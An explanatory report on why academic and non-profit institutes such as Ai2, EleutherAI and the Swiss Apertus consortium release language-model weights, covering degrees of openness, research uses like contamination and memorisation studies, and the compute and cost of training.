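# Releasing trained model weights from academic and non-profit research institutes

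## What it means to release model weights, and which institutes do it

An AI model such as the one behind a chatbot is mostly a very long list of numbers. Training software starts with random numbers, feeds in text, and adjusts the numbers after each batch so that the model predicts the next piece of text a little better. The model's weights are the values when training stops. To be used, they need an architecture, which is the plan for how the numbers combine layer by layer, and a program that applies both to a new input. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open source software, counts all of these together as an AI model. Engineers usually measure a model's size by its number of weights, or parameters. The larger of the two Apertus models, which Swiss public institutions train, has 70 billion. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes,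 which fits on an ordinary external disk.

Releasing a model's weights means putting the files that contain them online for download. Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of their strongest models. They keep the files on their own computers and sell access through a website or a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text and receive an answer. Other companies, many of them Chinese, publish their weights. A smaller group of universities, public consortia and non-profit institutes also publishes weights, often along with the training data and code.

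### What a download allows

A researcher with the weights can run the model on a laptop, a university cluster or a rented server. On a laptop or university cluster, the text can stay on the researcher's or university's own machines. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, give the example of Google's Gemma, which runs locally without sending anything to Google. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps even deleted prompts for 30 days. This difference can determine whether work with interview transcripts or patient records is possible.

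The downloaded copy also stays the same. A company can alter or retire the model behind its interface at any time, which makes studies that relied on it hard to repeat. Stoltz and colleagues think social scientists should care more about this than about benchmark scores, and advise them to start with small, open models.

Then there is what happens inside. An interface returns text, perhaps with a few probabilities attached. Someone who holds the weights can read every intermediate number the model computes on the way to an answer, and can change those numbers to see what the answer depends on. They can also go on training the model with examples of their own, which engineers call fine-tuning. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instella*, a paper from the chip company AMD, point out that many open-weight models are compact enough for researchers to do this on modest hardware. (The same operation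 can undo a developer's safety training.)

Released weights can't be recalled, because people can run and copy them without the developer's cooperation. A company that finds a fault in a model behind an interface can switch the model off or block a customer. An institute that finds a fault in published weights can take down its download page, but copies that people have already downloaded will still work, and their owners can pass them on. The Apertus developers ask people to register before downloading, partly so that they can send them updates, but users can ignore the message and keep the old model.

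### Degrees of openness

"Open" covers several quite different arrangements.

| Level | What an outsider gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface only | Answers, through a website or API | Claude |
| Gated weights | The weights, after giving a name, accepting terms or obtaining approval | Apertus 1.5 |
| Open weights | The weights, with training data and methods wholly or partly undisclosed | Kimi K2.6 |
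| Fully open | Weights, training data, code, recipes and documentation | Olmo 3 |

The rows can overlap, so they are not a strict ranking. Gating limits who may download a model, while full openness concerns how much is available to download. Apertus 1.5 combines the two. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a release of data, code and weights in which users must agree to an acceptable-use policy through a form before they can download the models.

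The difference between open weights and a fully open release matters most to scientists. Liu and colleagues explain that researchers who have only the weights cannot reproduce the training, study how the choice of data shaped the result, or properly check whether test questions leaked into the training text. Without that check, the scores used to compare models are less trustworthy.

A fully open release usually includes checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save during training. For example, *Introducing Olmicro*, published by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) on 30 November 2026, describes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints for five small models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, most of them saved every 1,000 training steps. Researchers can use checkpoints to find when an ability first appears, restart training from any of them, or compare two training methods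 from the same starting point.

Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition of "open source AI" requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make this possible, the developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of all the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must also list where to get any data that is publicly available or for sale. The data itself need not be public, so a model trained on hospital records could qualify even if the records never leave the hospital.

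Apertus goes further on data, since every dataset behind it is available for download, but it is arguably stricter about access. Users must agree to a use policy to get access, which is hard to reconcile with the first of the Open Source Initiative's freedoms, at least as worded. Xu and colleagues count five axes of openness: weights, data, code, recipes (the settings and sequence of training stages) and values. "Values" refers to a charter of principles for the model's behaviour, which the developers used in the later stages of training and published alongside the models. Most companies that publish weights provide no such account.

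Few well-known releases come close to either standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe the definition requires, though its introduction cites the Swiss model as one that published weights, data and training code. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gives Apertus 70B and two Olmo 3 models 89 points out of 100 for openness, and gives closed models such as OpenAI's o3 6 points. Companies can also score well if they choose to. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave 67 to one of the chipmaker NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which came with detailed technical reports, tools and datasets. The European Open Source AI Index grades data, weights, code, papers and licences separately. In August 2026 its list began with YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, followed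 by Apertus, BLOOMZ and Olmo. All four came from academic, public or non-profit projects.

### The institutes

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is the best-known philanthropic example. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up as a non-profit in Seattle in 2014, according to Ai2's *About us*. Its main language models are the Olmo family. Ai2's *Olmo 3*, from November 2025, presents models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and their "model flow", the institute's term for every stage, checkpoint, dataset and piece of software needed to make or change them.

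EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server and became a non-profit research institute in 2023. It works at a smaller scale, and its models are mostly research tools. One of its later projects, Comma (2025), is a pair of 7-billion-parameter models trained only on text that is in the public domain or openly licensed.

Apertus comes from a public consortium led by the two Swiss federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, with contributors from several other Swiss universities. Xu and colleagues report that the first generation was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages, using CSCS's Alps supercomputer. Version 1.5, from 2026, adds images and audio. Marin, by contrast, is a fully open project centred on a single university, Stanford.

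State money pays for the largest institute models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi launched an Institute of Foundation Models in May 2025, with further offices in Silicon Valley and Paris, according to the technology news site tbreak. Its K2 Horizon series of 2026 has six models of 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, all of which MBZUAI describes as fully open. At launch, though, MBZUAI's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* listed the final version of the 32-billion-parameter model and its intermediate checkpoints as still to come. Abu Dhabi also funds the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), whose Falcon models use training compute efficiently. When Ai2 compared Olmicro with other small models whose training compute it could estimate, only Falcon-H1 scored higher with a similar amount of compute. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes the weights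 of its InternLM language models and of Intern-S1, a model for scientific work.

Biology institutes that release model weights include the Arc Institute in California, which released the genome model Evo 2, and the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington, which developed RFdiffusion.

TII's Falcon models are not fully open, because the institute has not published all of their training data. Some companies have released fully open models. AMD released the weights, data and code for Instella, and Hugging Face, whose website hosts most open models, did the same for its SmolLM family.

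### From GPT-2 to Apertus

The argument over whether to publish weights began in February 2019, when OpenAI, then a non-profit, announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing the danger of machine-written disinformation and spam. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. OpenAI published a small version first, then larger ones in stages, and the full weights in November. In 2020 it offered access to the much larger GPT-3 through an interface but did not release the weights.

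EleutherAI formed largely to fill that gap. It released GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in 2021 and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, in early 2022. That summer BigScience released BLOOM, which had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 human languages. BigScience was a year-long workshop of more than 1,000 researchers. Hugging Face coordinated it, and the French state provided the supercomputer used to train BLOOM.

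EleutherAI released the Pythia suite in 2023 for a different purpose, which was to let others study training itself. It used one recipe to train models in a range of sizes and released checkpoints from throughout each run. Pythia became one of the most widely used suites of its kind, though Ai2 notes that it has aged considerably. Its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, and reads at most 2,048 tokens at once. Ai2 brought the same openness to models meant for ordinary use with the first OLMo in February 2024. Apertus 1.0, a 70-billion-parameter model whose owners are all public institutions, followed in September 2025.

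### Where institute models stand now

Closed models are the most capable, open-weight models from companies trail them by some months, and fully open models are further behind. The gap between closed and open-weight models is well measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. A closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

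This kind of lag grows daily until somebody releases a better model, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Averages are steadier, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the mean lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April, leads the open-weight models on that index with a score of 151.6, compared with 140.8 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025. The Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba make most of the other strong open-weight models on Epoch's list.

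Three or four months is probably the low end of the range, because the estimated lag depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its main index so that 60% of it rests on private test sets or held-out answers, and the gap between the best closed and best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The new version also covers different tasks, so the use of private material cannot explain all of the increase. The lag also varies by subject, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts it at 6 to 7 months for hacking and software security.

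These estimates cover open-weight models, so the lag for fully open ones has to be pieced together from other sources. Xu and colleagues write of their own field that fully open models "still trail their open-weight peers in capabilities". According to Ai2 (2025), Olmo 2 32B became the first fully open model to beat GPT-4o mini in March 2025, eight months after OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model that was not its best. In December 2025, the K2 Team (2025), in *K2-V2*, called MBZUAI's new model the strongest fully open one and said that it approached Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that Alibaba had first released that spring. On the developers' own figures, the best fully open model was more than half a year behind a good open-weight model, which was itself behind the closed ones.

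Institute models trail the strongest open-weight models partly because they are far smaller. By Ai2's account, its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size after training on roughly a sixth as many tokens, so the gap at equal size is modest.

K2 Horizon may have narrowed the gap. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave the model a score of 47 in early September, 30 points above its predecessor. That score can't be compared with the 46 that Kimi K3.1 Pro received in October, because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in between. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* lists K2 Horizon at 31, presumably on another version of the index, where comparable models have a median of 18. A score of 31 is strong for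 a model of its size, but does not put it level with Kimi.

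## Why institutes release weights, and what the releases have been used for

People who only want a good model to run can download one from Moonshot or Alibaba, so an institute that releases a weaker one needs another reason. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) gives the usual reason, that outsiders should be able to reproduce results and test claims about a model without having to trust its developer. Institutes also hope to train researchers, serve languages that companies neglect, depend less on a few suppliers, and earn credit. The evidence that releases achieve these aims is uneven and is strongest for research that cannot be done with closed models, though much of that research needed more than the weights.

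### Checking published claims

Readers can check little of what a paper says a model can do if nobody else can run the model. The best-known dispute over this concerned AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structure of proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Nature published the paper in May 2024 without the code or the weights. Scientists could use the model only through a web server, and only for non-commercial work.

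Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues set out the complaint in an open letter to the journal, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. The server allowed ten predictions a day and did not accept new drug-like molecules, so outsiders could not test one of the paper's central claims, that AlphaFold 3 could predict how such molecules bind. Roland Dunbrack, one of the letter's ten authors, had reviewed the paper for Nature and repeatedly asked for the code, but never got it. The paper included pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm that a programmer can follow, but turning it into a working program would take months by the letter's estimate. More than 1,000 scientists eventually signed, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*.

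Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal's policy is meant to make data and code available "upon reasonable request", but editors can grant exceptions after weighing matters such as biosecurity, and they then ask for substitutes such as pseudocode. Biosecurity does not seem to have been DeepMind's main reason. An opinion piece in Undark pointed out that the company had never explicitly cited it as a reason. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, an extract from Nature's news coverage, reports that DeepMind wanted to balance research access against commercial interests. DeepMind's spin-off Isomorphic Labs was using the model to look for drugs.

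A Nature editorial made a better argument. According to GGR Newsletter's summary, it held that private money pays for most research and that journals should engage with privately funded work rather than leave it unpublished. Later work gives that view some support, because the published description of AlphaFold 3 was enough for others to build on. A group at MIT released Boltz-1 in November 2024, with weights and training code under a licence that allows commercial use, and reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's. The academic-led OpenFold consortium released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025. Both projects used a great deal of computing time and expert labour to recreate a model that already existed.

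DeepMind also gave way. After the first 500 signatures, it promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and it just about met that deadline. Goddard (2024) announced the code's release on 11 November 2024 in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, a message to a mailing list at the University of California, San Francisco. Only academics could get the weights, and they had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval.

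So the delayed and gated release gave the critics most of what they had asked for, but it came too late for the reviewers, who could have received the code in confidence during the review without any public release. An institute that worries about misuse can likewise let a few people verify a paper before it decides whether to release the model to everyone.

Formal rules rarely determine whether weights are released. Nature's policy allowed the AlphaFold 3 paper to appear without the model's weights. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, encourages authors to release code and data but accepts papers without them, and asks what safeguards accompany a risky release. Since January 2023, the US National Institutes of Health has required grant applicants to submit a plan for sharing scientific data, defined as the recorded facts needed to validate findings. It is not obvious whether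 this definition includes a trained model's weights.

### Finding test questions in the training data

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A model trained on the questions will score too high, so developers search the training text for copies and delete them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that are harder to spot because they pose the same problem in different words. The team, most of whom work at Arb Research, chose Olmo 3 because Ai2 had published the model's training data.

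A research team searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text, for duplicates of benchmark questions. A program converted each passage into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to passages with similar content, and the team retrieved the passages closest to each test question. An AI model then judged whether learning to solve the passage would be enough to solve the question, in which case the passage counted as a duplicate. Every exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, had at least one duplicate, and so did 76% of a set of problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. The usual filters look mainly for shared strings of characters or words, and no single filter the team tried would have removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

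The search also found that at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which Ai2 reports Olmo's scores, appeared word for word in the post-training data. Ai2 has since corrected this mistake.

To see whether duplicates raise scores, the team fine-tuned models on them. They used MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, because they had found no duplicates of it in Olmo's data. They generated four duplicates for each of 125 of its 250 questions, and replaced 500 examples in an ordinary training set of 10,000 with these duplicates. This matched the rate they had estimated for MBPP, which was four duplicates of a question per 10,000 examples. After ten passes through this set, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 percentage points higher on the other 125 questions than a copy trained without duplicates. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gained 9.9 and 11.4 points. Olmo's score stayed flat on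 a different set of detective puzzles.

The evidence for the leak is much stronger than the evidence for its effect. After five passes, Olmo's two copies did equally well on the unseen questions, and the later gap is partly due to the clean copy getting worse. The detective puzzles are a poor control because Olmo scores close to chance on them either way. In a separate experiment with MBPP duplicates, scores also rose on a second programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like ordinary learning. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that benchmark gains are confounded, but say explicitly that they are not calling the gains illusory.

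The search required the published training data, and the final weights could not have replaced it. The fine-tuning needed only weights, and Alibaba's open-weight models worked just as well. The paper adds that readers should not conclude that Olmo is unusually contaminated, because the same search is impossible on models whose training data are secret. If readers drew that conclusion anyway, openness would damage Ai2's reputation.

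### Following memorisation through training

Language models can repeat parts of their training text word for word, which matters for privacy and copyright, so developers would like to know in advance which passages a large model will memorise. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested whether they could predict this from a smaller model, or from the same model partway through training. They used EleutherAI's Pythia suite and counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. The table shows the results for the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters.

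| Model used for the forecast | Forecasts that were right | Memorised passages it caught |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters, fully trained | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 1.4 billion, fully trained | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 6.9 billion, fully trained | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12 billion, about 16% of the way through | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 12 billion, about 86% of the way through | 94.3% | 91.6% |

The last column matters most to a developer with a sensitive passage to protect. If a small model memorises the passage, the large one almost certainly will too, but if the small model doesn't, the large one still may well. The developer can make a good forecast only after spending most of the training budget.

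This comparison was possible only because every Pythia model was trained on the same text in the same published order, and EleutherAI had saved checkpoints along the way. Biderman and colleagues reported that, among the alternatives available in 2023, some of the BLOOM models had only three checkpoints, the chip company Cerebras had published none for its suite, and the training data differed slightly between EleutherAI's older GPT-Neo models.

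There is a weakness in the 32-token test, which is that a model may complete an easy passage correctly without ever having seen it. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, wanted to measure how much better a model predicts a passage *because* it trained on it. Nobody can observe the same model without that training, so they borrowed a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

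memorisation = (change in score on the trained passages) − (change in score on held-out passages)

The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a passage. For both training and held-out passages, the team measured the change in score from the checkpoint just before the model saw the training passages to a later checkpoint. The model never trained on the held-out passages, so their change estimates how much it would have improved anyway. The team applied this method to 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 checkpoints. The method required the training data, the order of the data and the checkpoints.

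Larger models memorised more and forgot less. At the end of the first pass through the data, the models had best memorised the passages they were trained on last, while their memorisation of many earlier ones had faded. Lesci and colleagues therefore suggest placing text near the start of training if a model should learn from it but not memorise it. Their finding contradicts EleutherAI's own paper, *Pythia* (2023), which reports that a passage's position makes no difference. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the two teams used different measures and statistics. They also found that, averaged over many passages, memorisation in small models predicts memorisation in large ones quite well. This is compatible with the table above, which concerns particular passages.

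*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) used the same files to compare 64 passages that a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model memorised with 64 that it did not. The model's predictions for the two groups began to diverge within the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. This suggests that memorisation may be predictable earlier than the 2023 study found, though the sample is small. EleutherAI had not published the optimiser states, the running averages that training software uses to decide how far to move each weight, so the team had to estimate them. The team also could not confirm between 10% and 20% of the passages on the 2023 list of memorised text, probably because small differences in hardware and software slightly change the model's numerical results. Releasing weights, data and checkpoints therefore does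 not guarantee that others can reproduce a result exactly.

*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts which passages a model will memorise during fine-tuning, using signals from the base model alone. In most of the cases tested, it scored at least 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier must be trained on one earlier fine-tuning run, but it needs no pretraining data or intermediate checkpoints, so an ordinary open-weight model is enough.

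### Medicine: two studies with different needs

The ending of a drug's name often indicates its class, as -cillin does for antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of a model's apparent knowledge of medicines comes from the ending alone. For 653 real drugs, they replaced the beginning of the name, the ending, or both with invented syllables and measured how the model's answer probabilities shifted. If an invented name with a real ending gets almost the same response as the real drug, the model is relying on the ending.

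The full analysis used a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. On multiple-choice questions about what a drug is, the model relied mainly on the ending of the name for 120 drugs and on the complete name for 115. For another 384 (59%), its responses to the real name and to a nonsense word did not reliably differ. On questions about whether a drug works for some condition, the corresponding figures were 80, 172 and 334.

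For Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), the team took the model's probabilities from the released weights, counted how often each drug occurs in the released training text, and used the released checkpoints to find that the model learns the endings of drug names early and particular drugs later. On the multiple-choice questions, the model's reliance on the ending had a modest correlation of −0.21 with how common a drug was. On the other questions, there was no significant correlation. The paper says without qualification that the model relies more on the ending for rarer drugs, but only the multiple-choice result supports this.

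The team also tested whether models, including Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, accept fictitious drugs as real. Interface access was enough to show the behaviour in closed models. But the team could not trace it to the training text in those models, or measure how much of it depended on the ending and how much on the name, because many closed models do not provide the probabilities needed for that measurement.

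Ai2 says that a fully open model was essential for all the outside studies it cites, but its own description of one suggests that open weights would have been enough. Ai2's *Clinical NLP using Olmo* (2025) describes how Hiba Ahsan, a PhD student at Northeastern University, and colleagues looked for the places inside Olmo that represent a patient's gender or race. When they asked the model to write case descriptions for certain conditions, it over-represented one gender. They found the components that carried gender and made small edits to them, which reversed the bias. The same edits changed which patients the model judged to be at higher risk of depression. The resulting paper, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), is good evidence for releasing weights, because the team had to read and alter the numbers inside the model. But any open-weight model of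 a suitable size allows that, and Ai2's account of the method mentions neither the training data nor the checkpoints.

Weights alone give limited reproducibility, because they let a researcher repeat an experiment on a model but not the training that produced it.

### Releases designed for study

Recent studies have used intermediate checkpoints to track how models change during post-training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examines models' tendency to agree with whatever the user suggests. It compares Olmo 2 at four points, because Ai2 published a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, but Qwen2.5 and Mistral at only two, the base model and the finished one. *Represented but misread* (2026) covers six base models and follows the changes stage by stage in the three that have such checkpoints, Olmo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5.

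Ai2 built Olmicro, its suite of five small models from November 2026, for this kind of research. All five went through the same three stages of training. Pretraining used between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens, depending on the model's size, and each of the other two stages added 100 billion. Along with the 1,707 checkpoints, Ai2 published the training data, code and logs, and some shorter experiments with alternative designs. Ai2 reports that a trend line through the scores of the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points.

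Olmicro has drawbacks for research. Its larger models were trained on far more text than its smaller ones, so simply comparing the finished models mixes the effect of size with the effect of data. Pythia used the same amount of data for every model size. Also, 80% of Olmicro's layers are recurrent, unlike those of a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Findings from Olmicro may therefore not apply to transformers and need to be checked separately.

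Other institutes can also build on such a release. *SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite of models from the Institute of Science Tokyo and two Japanese national research institutes, trained on text that Ai2 had collected for Olmo 3. The models belong to an experimental family that recovers a whole text from noise instead of writing it word by word. The paper lists five earlier releases in this family. Three included only final weights, it lists no weights for the other two, and none included intermediate checkpoints or the order of the data.

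SwaFlow has 386 saved states, which include the optimiser states missing from Pythia, and these made a controlled experiment possible. At every size, the models had failed to use an intact opening such as a user's prompt, and had scored at chance on multiple-choice tests. A final checkpoint could have revealed this weakness, but finding what removed it took an earlier one. The team went back to a state saved shortly before the end of the run and trained a branch on texts whose openings were often left intact, while the original run continued as before. In the branch, the prompt began to help.

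Releasing more files creates more chances for mistakes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that the last checkpoint of one training stage of Olmo 2 1B did not match the version in the repository's main branch, although the two should have been the same according to the repository. The mismatch may have affected some of the measurements.

### Training researchers, serving languages and staying independent

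Small models make this research feasible for students. Pretraining the smallest Olmicro takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs, or roughly 190 GPU-hours. The largest takes about a week on sixteen such machines, or about 21,500 GPU-hours, which few departments could spare for an exercise. Experiments on a finished model need far less computing, and Ahsan's team ran theirs on a single GPU. The evidence that releases improve teaching is mostly anecdotal, like this example. Building a model also trains the people who do it, probably better than using a downloaded one would, but that benefit does not depend on publishing the weights.

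Institutes can point to their training data as a sign of support for neglected languages. Apertus's training text, for example, includes more than 1,000 languages. But including a language is weak evidence that the model writes it well, and a language with very little text online may benefit little. Released weights can be trained further, so a university or broadcaster that holds texts in the language can improve the model without having to persuade a company that the market is worth it. The research suites lag behind in language coverage. Pythia was trained on English documents, which Lesci and colleagues name as a limit on their results, so their advice about the order of training data may not hold for Romansh or Yoruba.

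Independence from providers is a better-supported reason for releasing weights. Stoltz and colleagues cite research showing that OpenAI's models can change even within what the company presents as the same version. Downloaded weights solve this problem, whether they come from an institute or a company. Institute releases also protect researchers if companies stop publishing weights, since companies publish them only while it suits their business. Ai2 makes the argument at the national level too, worrying that American researchers increasingly rely on models from abroad.

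The independence is only partial. Stoltz and colleagues note that NVIDIA has more than 90% of the GPU market and that companies own most of the websites that host weights. They name Zenodo, run by the physics laboratory CERN, as a non-profit alternative. Some models also depend on a company's model for their training data. FriendliAI's *OLMo 2 32B MeditronFO* describes a medical model based on Olmo 2, with 533,888 training examples whose answers all came from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Parts of an institute's own release can also become harder to obtain. The Pile, the collection of text on which Pythia was trained, can no longer be downloaded directly from EleutherAI because of copyright problems, which presumably makes the memorisation studies harder for newcomers to repeat.

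### Credit and what downloads measure

Institutes openly seek recognition. At the end of 2025, Ai2 told its newsletter readers that it ranked first among open model builders on a Hugging Face chart. Openness also helps with hiring. One researcher wrote in Interconnects that the work on open language models "was probably the main reason I joined AI2". Because companies pay far more, this hiring advantage may matter as much to an institute as citations.

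Download counts, however, are a poor measure of scientific value. On Ai2's *OLMo Suite* page, Hugging Face showed 20,600 downloads for the 1-billion-parameter Olmo from July 2024 and 476 for the 7-billion-parameter version, a difference far too large to reflect their relative usefulness to science. Software that downloads a model every time it runs can inflate the count, while a university that downloads it once and shares it among a hundred students adds very little. A model's count also excludes downloads of its training data, which in Olmo 3's case exposed the leaked test questions.

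A list of findings by outside researchers is more informative. Ai2 has begun to keep one, which includes studies of unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and the reuse of human-written text. Such a list has its own bias because the institute chooses what goes on it. It becomes useful for planning a release when it records whether each study used the weights, the data or the checkpoints.

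## Planning the compute and the team

An institute that wants to train a language model can estimate the computing it needs with one multiplication:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. When a model predicts the next token, it uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust that weight then takes about four more FLOPs.

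Training Apertus 1.0 70B took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens). For version 1.5, the Swiss team trained the same model on another 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 13% of the original amount.

The formula leaves out some operations, mainly those that compare each token with the ones before it, and the number of these per token grows as texts get longer. The training log that Xu and colleagues published implies about 9% more operations per token than the formula gives for most of the 70B run, when texts had up to 8,192 tokens, and more than three times as many in the last stage, when texts had up to 262,144 tokens. The formula is accurate enough for a first plan that leaves out very long texts.

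### From operations to GPU-hours

The next step is to divide by the speed of the chips, but using their rated speed greatly underestimates the time needed. The NVIDIA GH200 chips in the Alps supercomputer are rated at 989 trillion operations per second. At that speed, training the 70B model on 2 trillion tokens would have taken about 236,000 GPU-hours. It actually took 1.5 million: 512 nodes (the separate machines that make up a supercomputer) × 4 chips × 734 hours.

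Most of the gap arises because the chips rarely run at full speed. They wait for data from memory or from each other, and CSCS also limits the power each one may draw. The 70B run reached between 20% and 33% of the rated speed. At the speeds in the log, it would have needed only about 1.0 million GPU-hours. Starting jobs, saving and loading checkpoints, and stalls before failures took up the other half a million.

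Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, found a similar gap on university hardware. They timed the training of several models on one to eight GPUs, and the Pythia models took six times as long as the simple estimate. They avoided much of this loss by trying combinations of standard software settings, which made training 4.3 times faster on average and cut the time to train the 1-billion-parameter Pythia on four A100 chips from 41 days to 18. Their method of estimating training time is worth copying because it takes only minutes. They timed a few training steps on the real machine and multiplied the average time per step by the total number of steps. The result doesn't include the time that a long run loses to interruptions.

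Ai2 pretrained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5.5 trillion tokens in about 980,000 GPU-hours, using about 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula. That is nearly twice as many FLOP per GPU-hour as in the Apertus 70B run. Ai2 had a cluster to itself, but its model was also less than half the size and trained on at most half as many chips, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a machine.

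The log for Apertus 1.5 gives these totals:

| Part of the training | Nodes | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, main stages | 256 | 220 | 225,000 |
| 8B, extension to long texts | 256 | 45 | 46,000 |
| 70B, main stages | 512 | 734 | 1,503,000 |
| 70B, extension to long texts | 512 | 133 | 272,000 |
| Total | | | about 2 million |

However, the team's allocation for the whole project was 9 million GPU-hours. Xu and colleagues do not itemise the other 7 million, but they say the log leaves out post-training, evaluation, trial runs to compare settings and datasets, some phases missing from the records, and idle time on reserved chips. The team also discarded its first attempt at the opening stage of the 8B model. A complete stage of that kind took about 45,000 GPU-hours, so the discarded run can account for only a small part of the 7 million.

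An institute that requested computing time only for the final training run would therefore have asked for less than a quarter of what this project received. The ratio will differ for other projects. Apertus 1.5 added images, audio and a new post-training sequence, all of which needed experiments. A project that reuses a tested recipe should need fewer experiments.

### Price and energy

An institute without a supercomputer would have to rent chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed NVIDIA H100 rentals from specialised cloud companies stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The GH200 contains a GPU of the same generation, so these prices are a reasonable guide to what the compute for Apertus 1.5 would have cost on the open market. The 2 million logged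 GPU-hours would have cost between $5.5 million and $7.1 million, and the 9 million between $25 million and $32 million. The consortium did not pay these sums, because CSCS granted it the time on Alps. These estimates also exclude salaries.

Ai2 reports that Olmo 3 took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, from the start of pretraining to the evaluation of the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. That would cost $2.75 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, or $3.8 million at the October 2026 rate. The total includes nine days of post-training, but not the experiments on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer that Ai2 used to develop the recipe.

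| Project | GPU-hours | Chip | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5, whole allocation | 9 million | GH200 | $25 million |
| Apertus 1.5, logged pretraining | 2 million | GH200 | $5.5 million |
| Olmo 3 32B, first reasoning model | 1.4 million | H100 | $3.8 million |
| Olmo 3.1, extra reinforcement learning | 113,000 | H100 | $310,000 |
| Olmicro 2.7B | 21,500 | B300 | $79,000 |
| Olmicro 275M | 190 | B300 | $700 |

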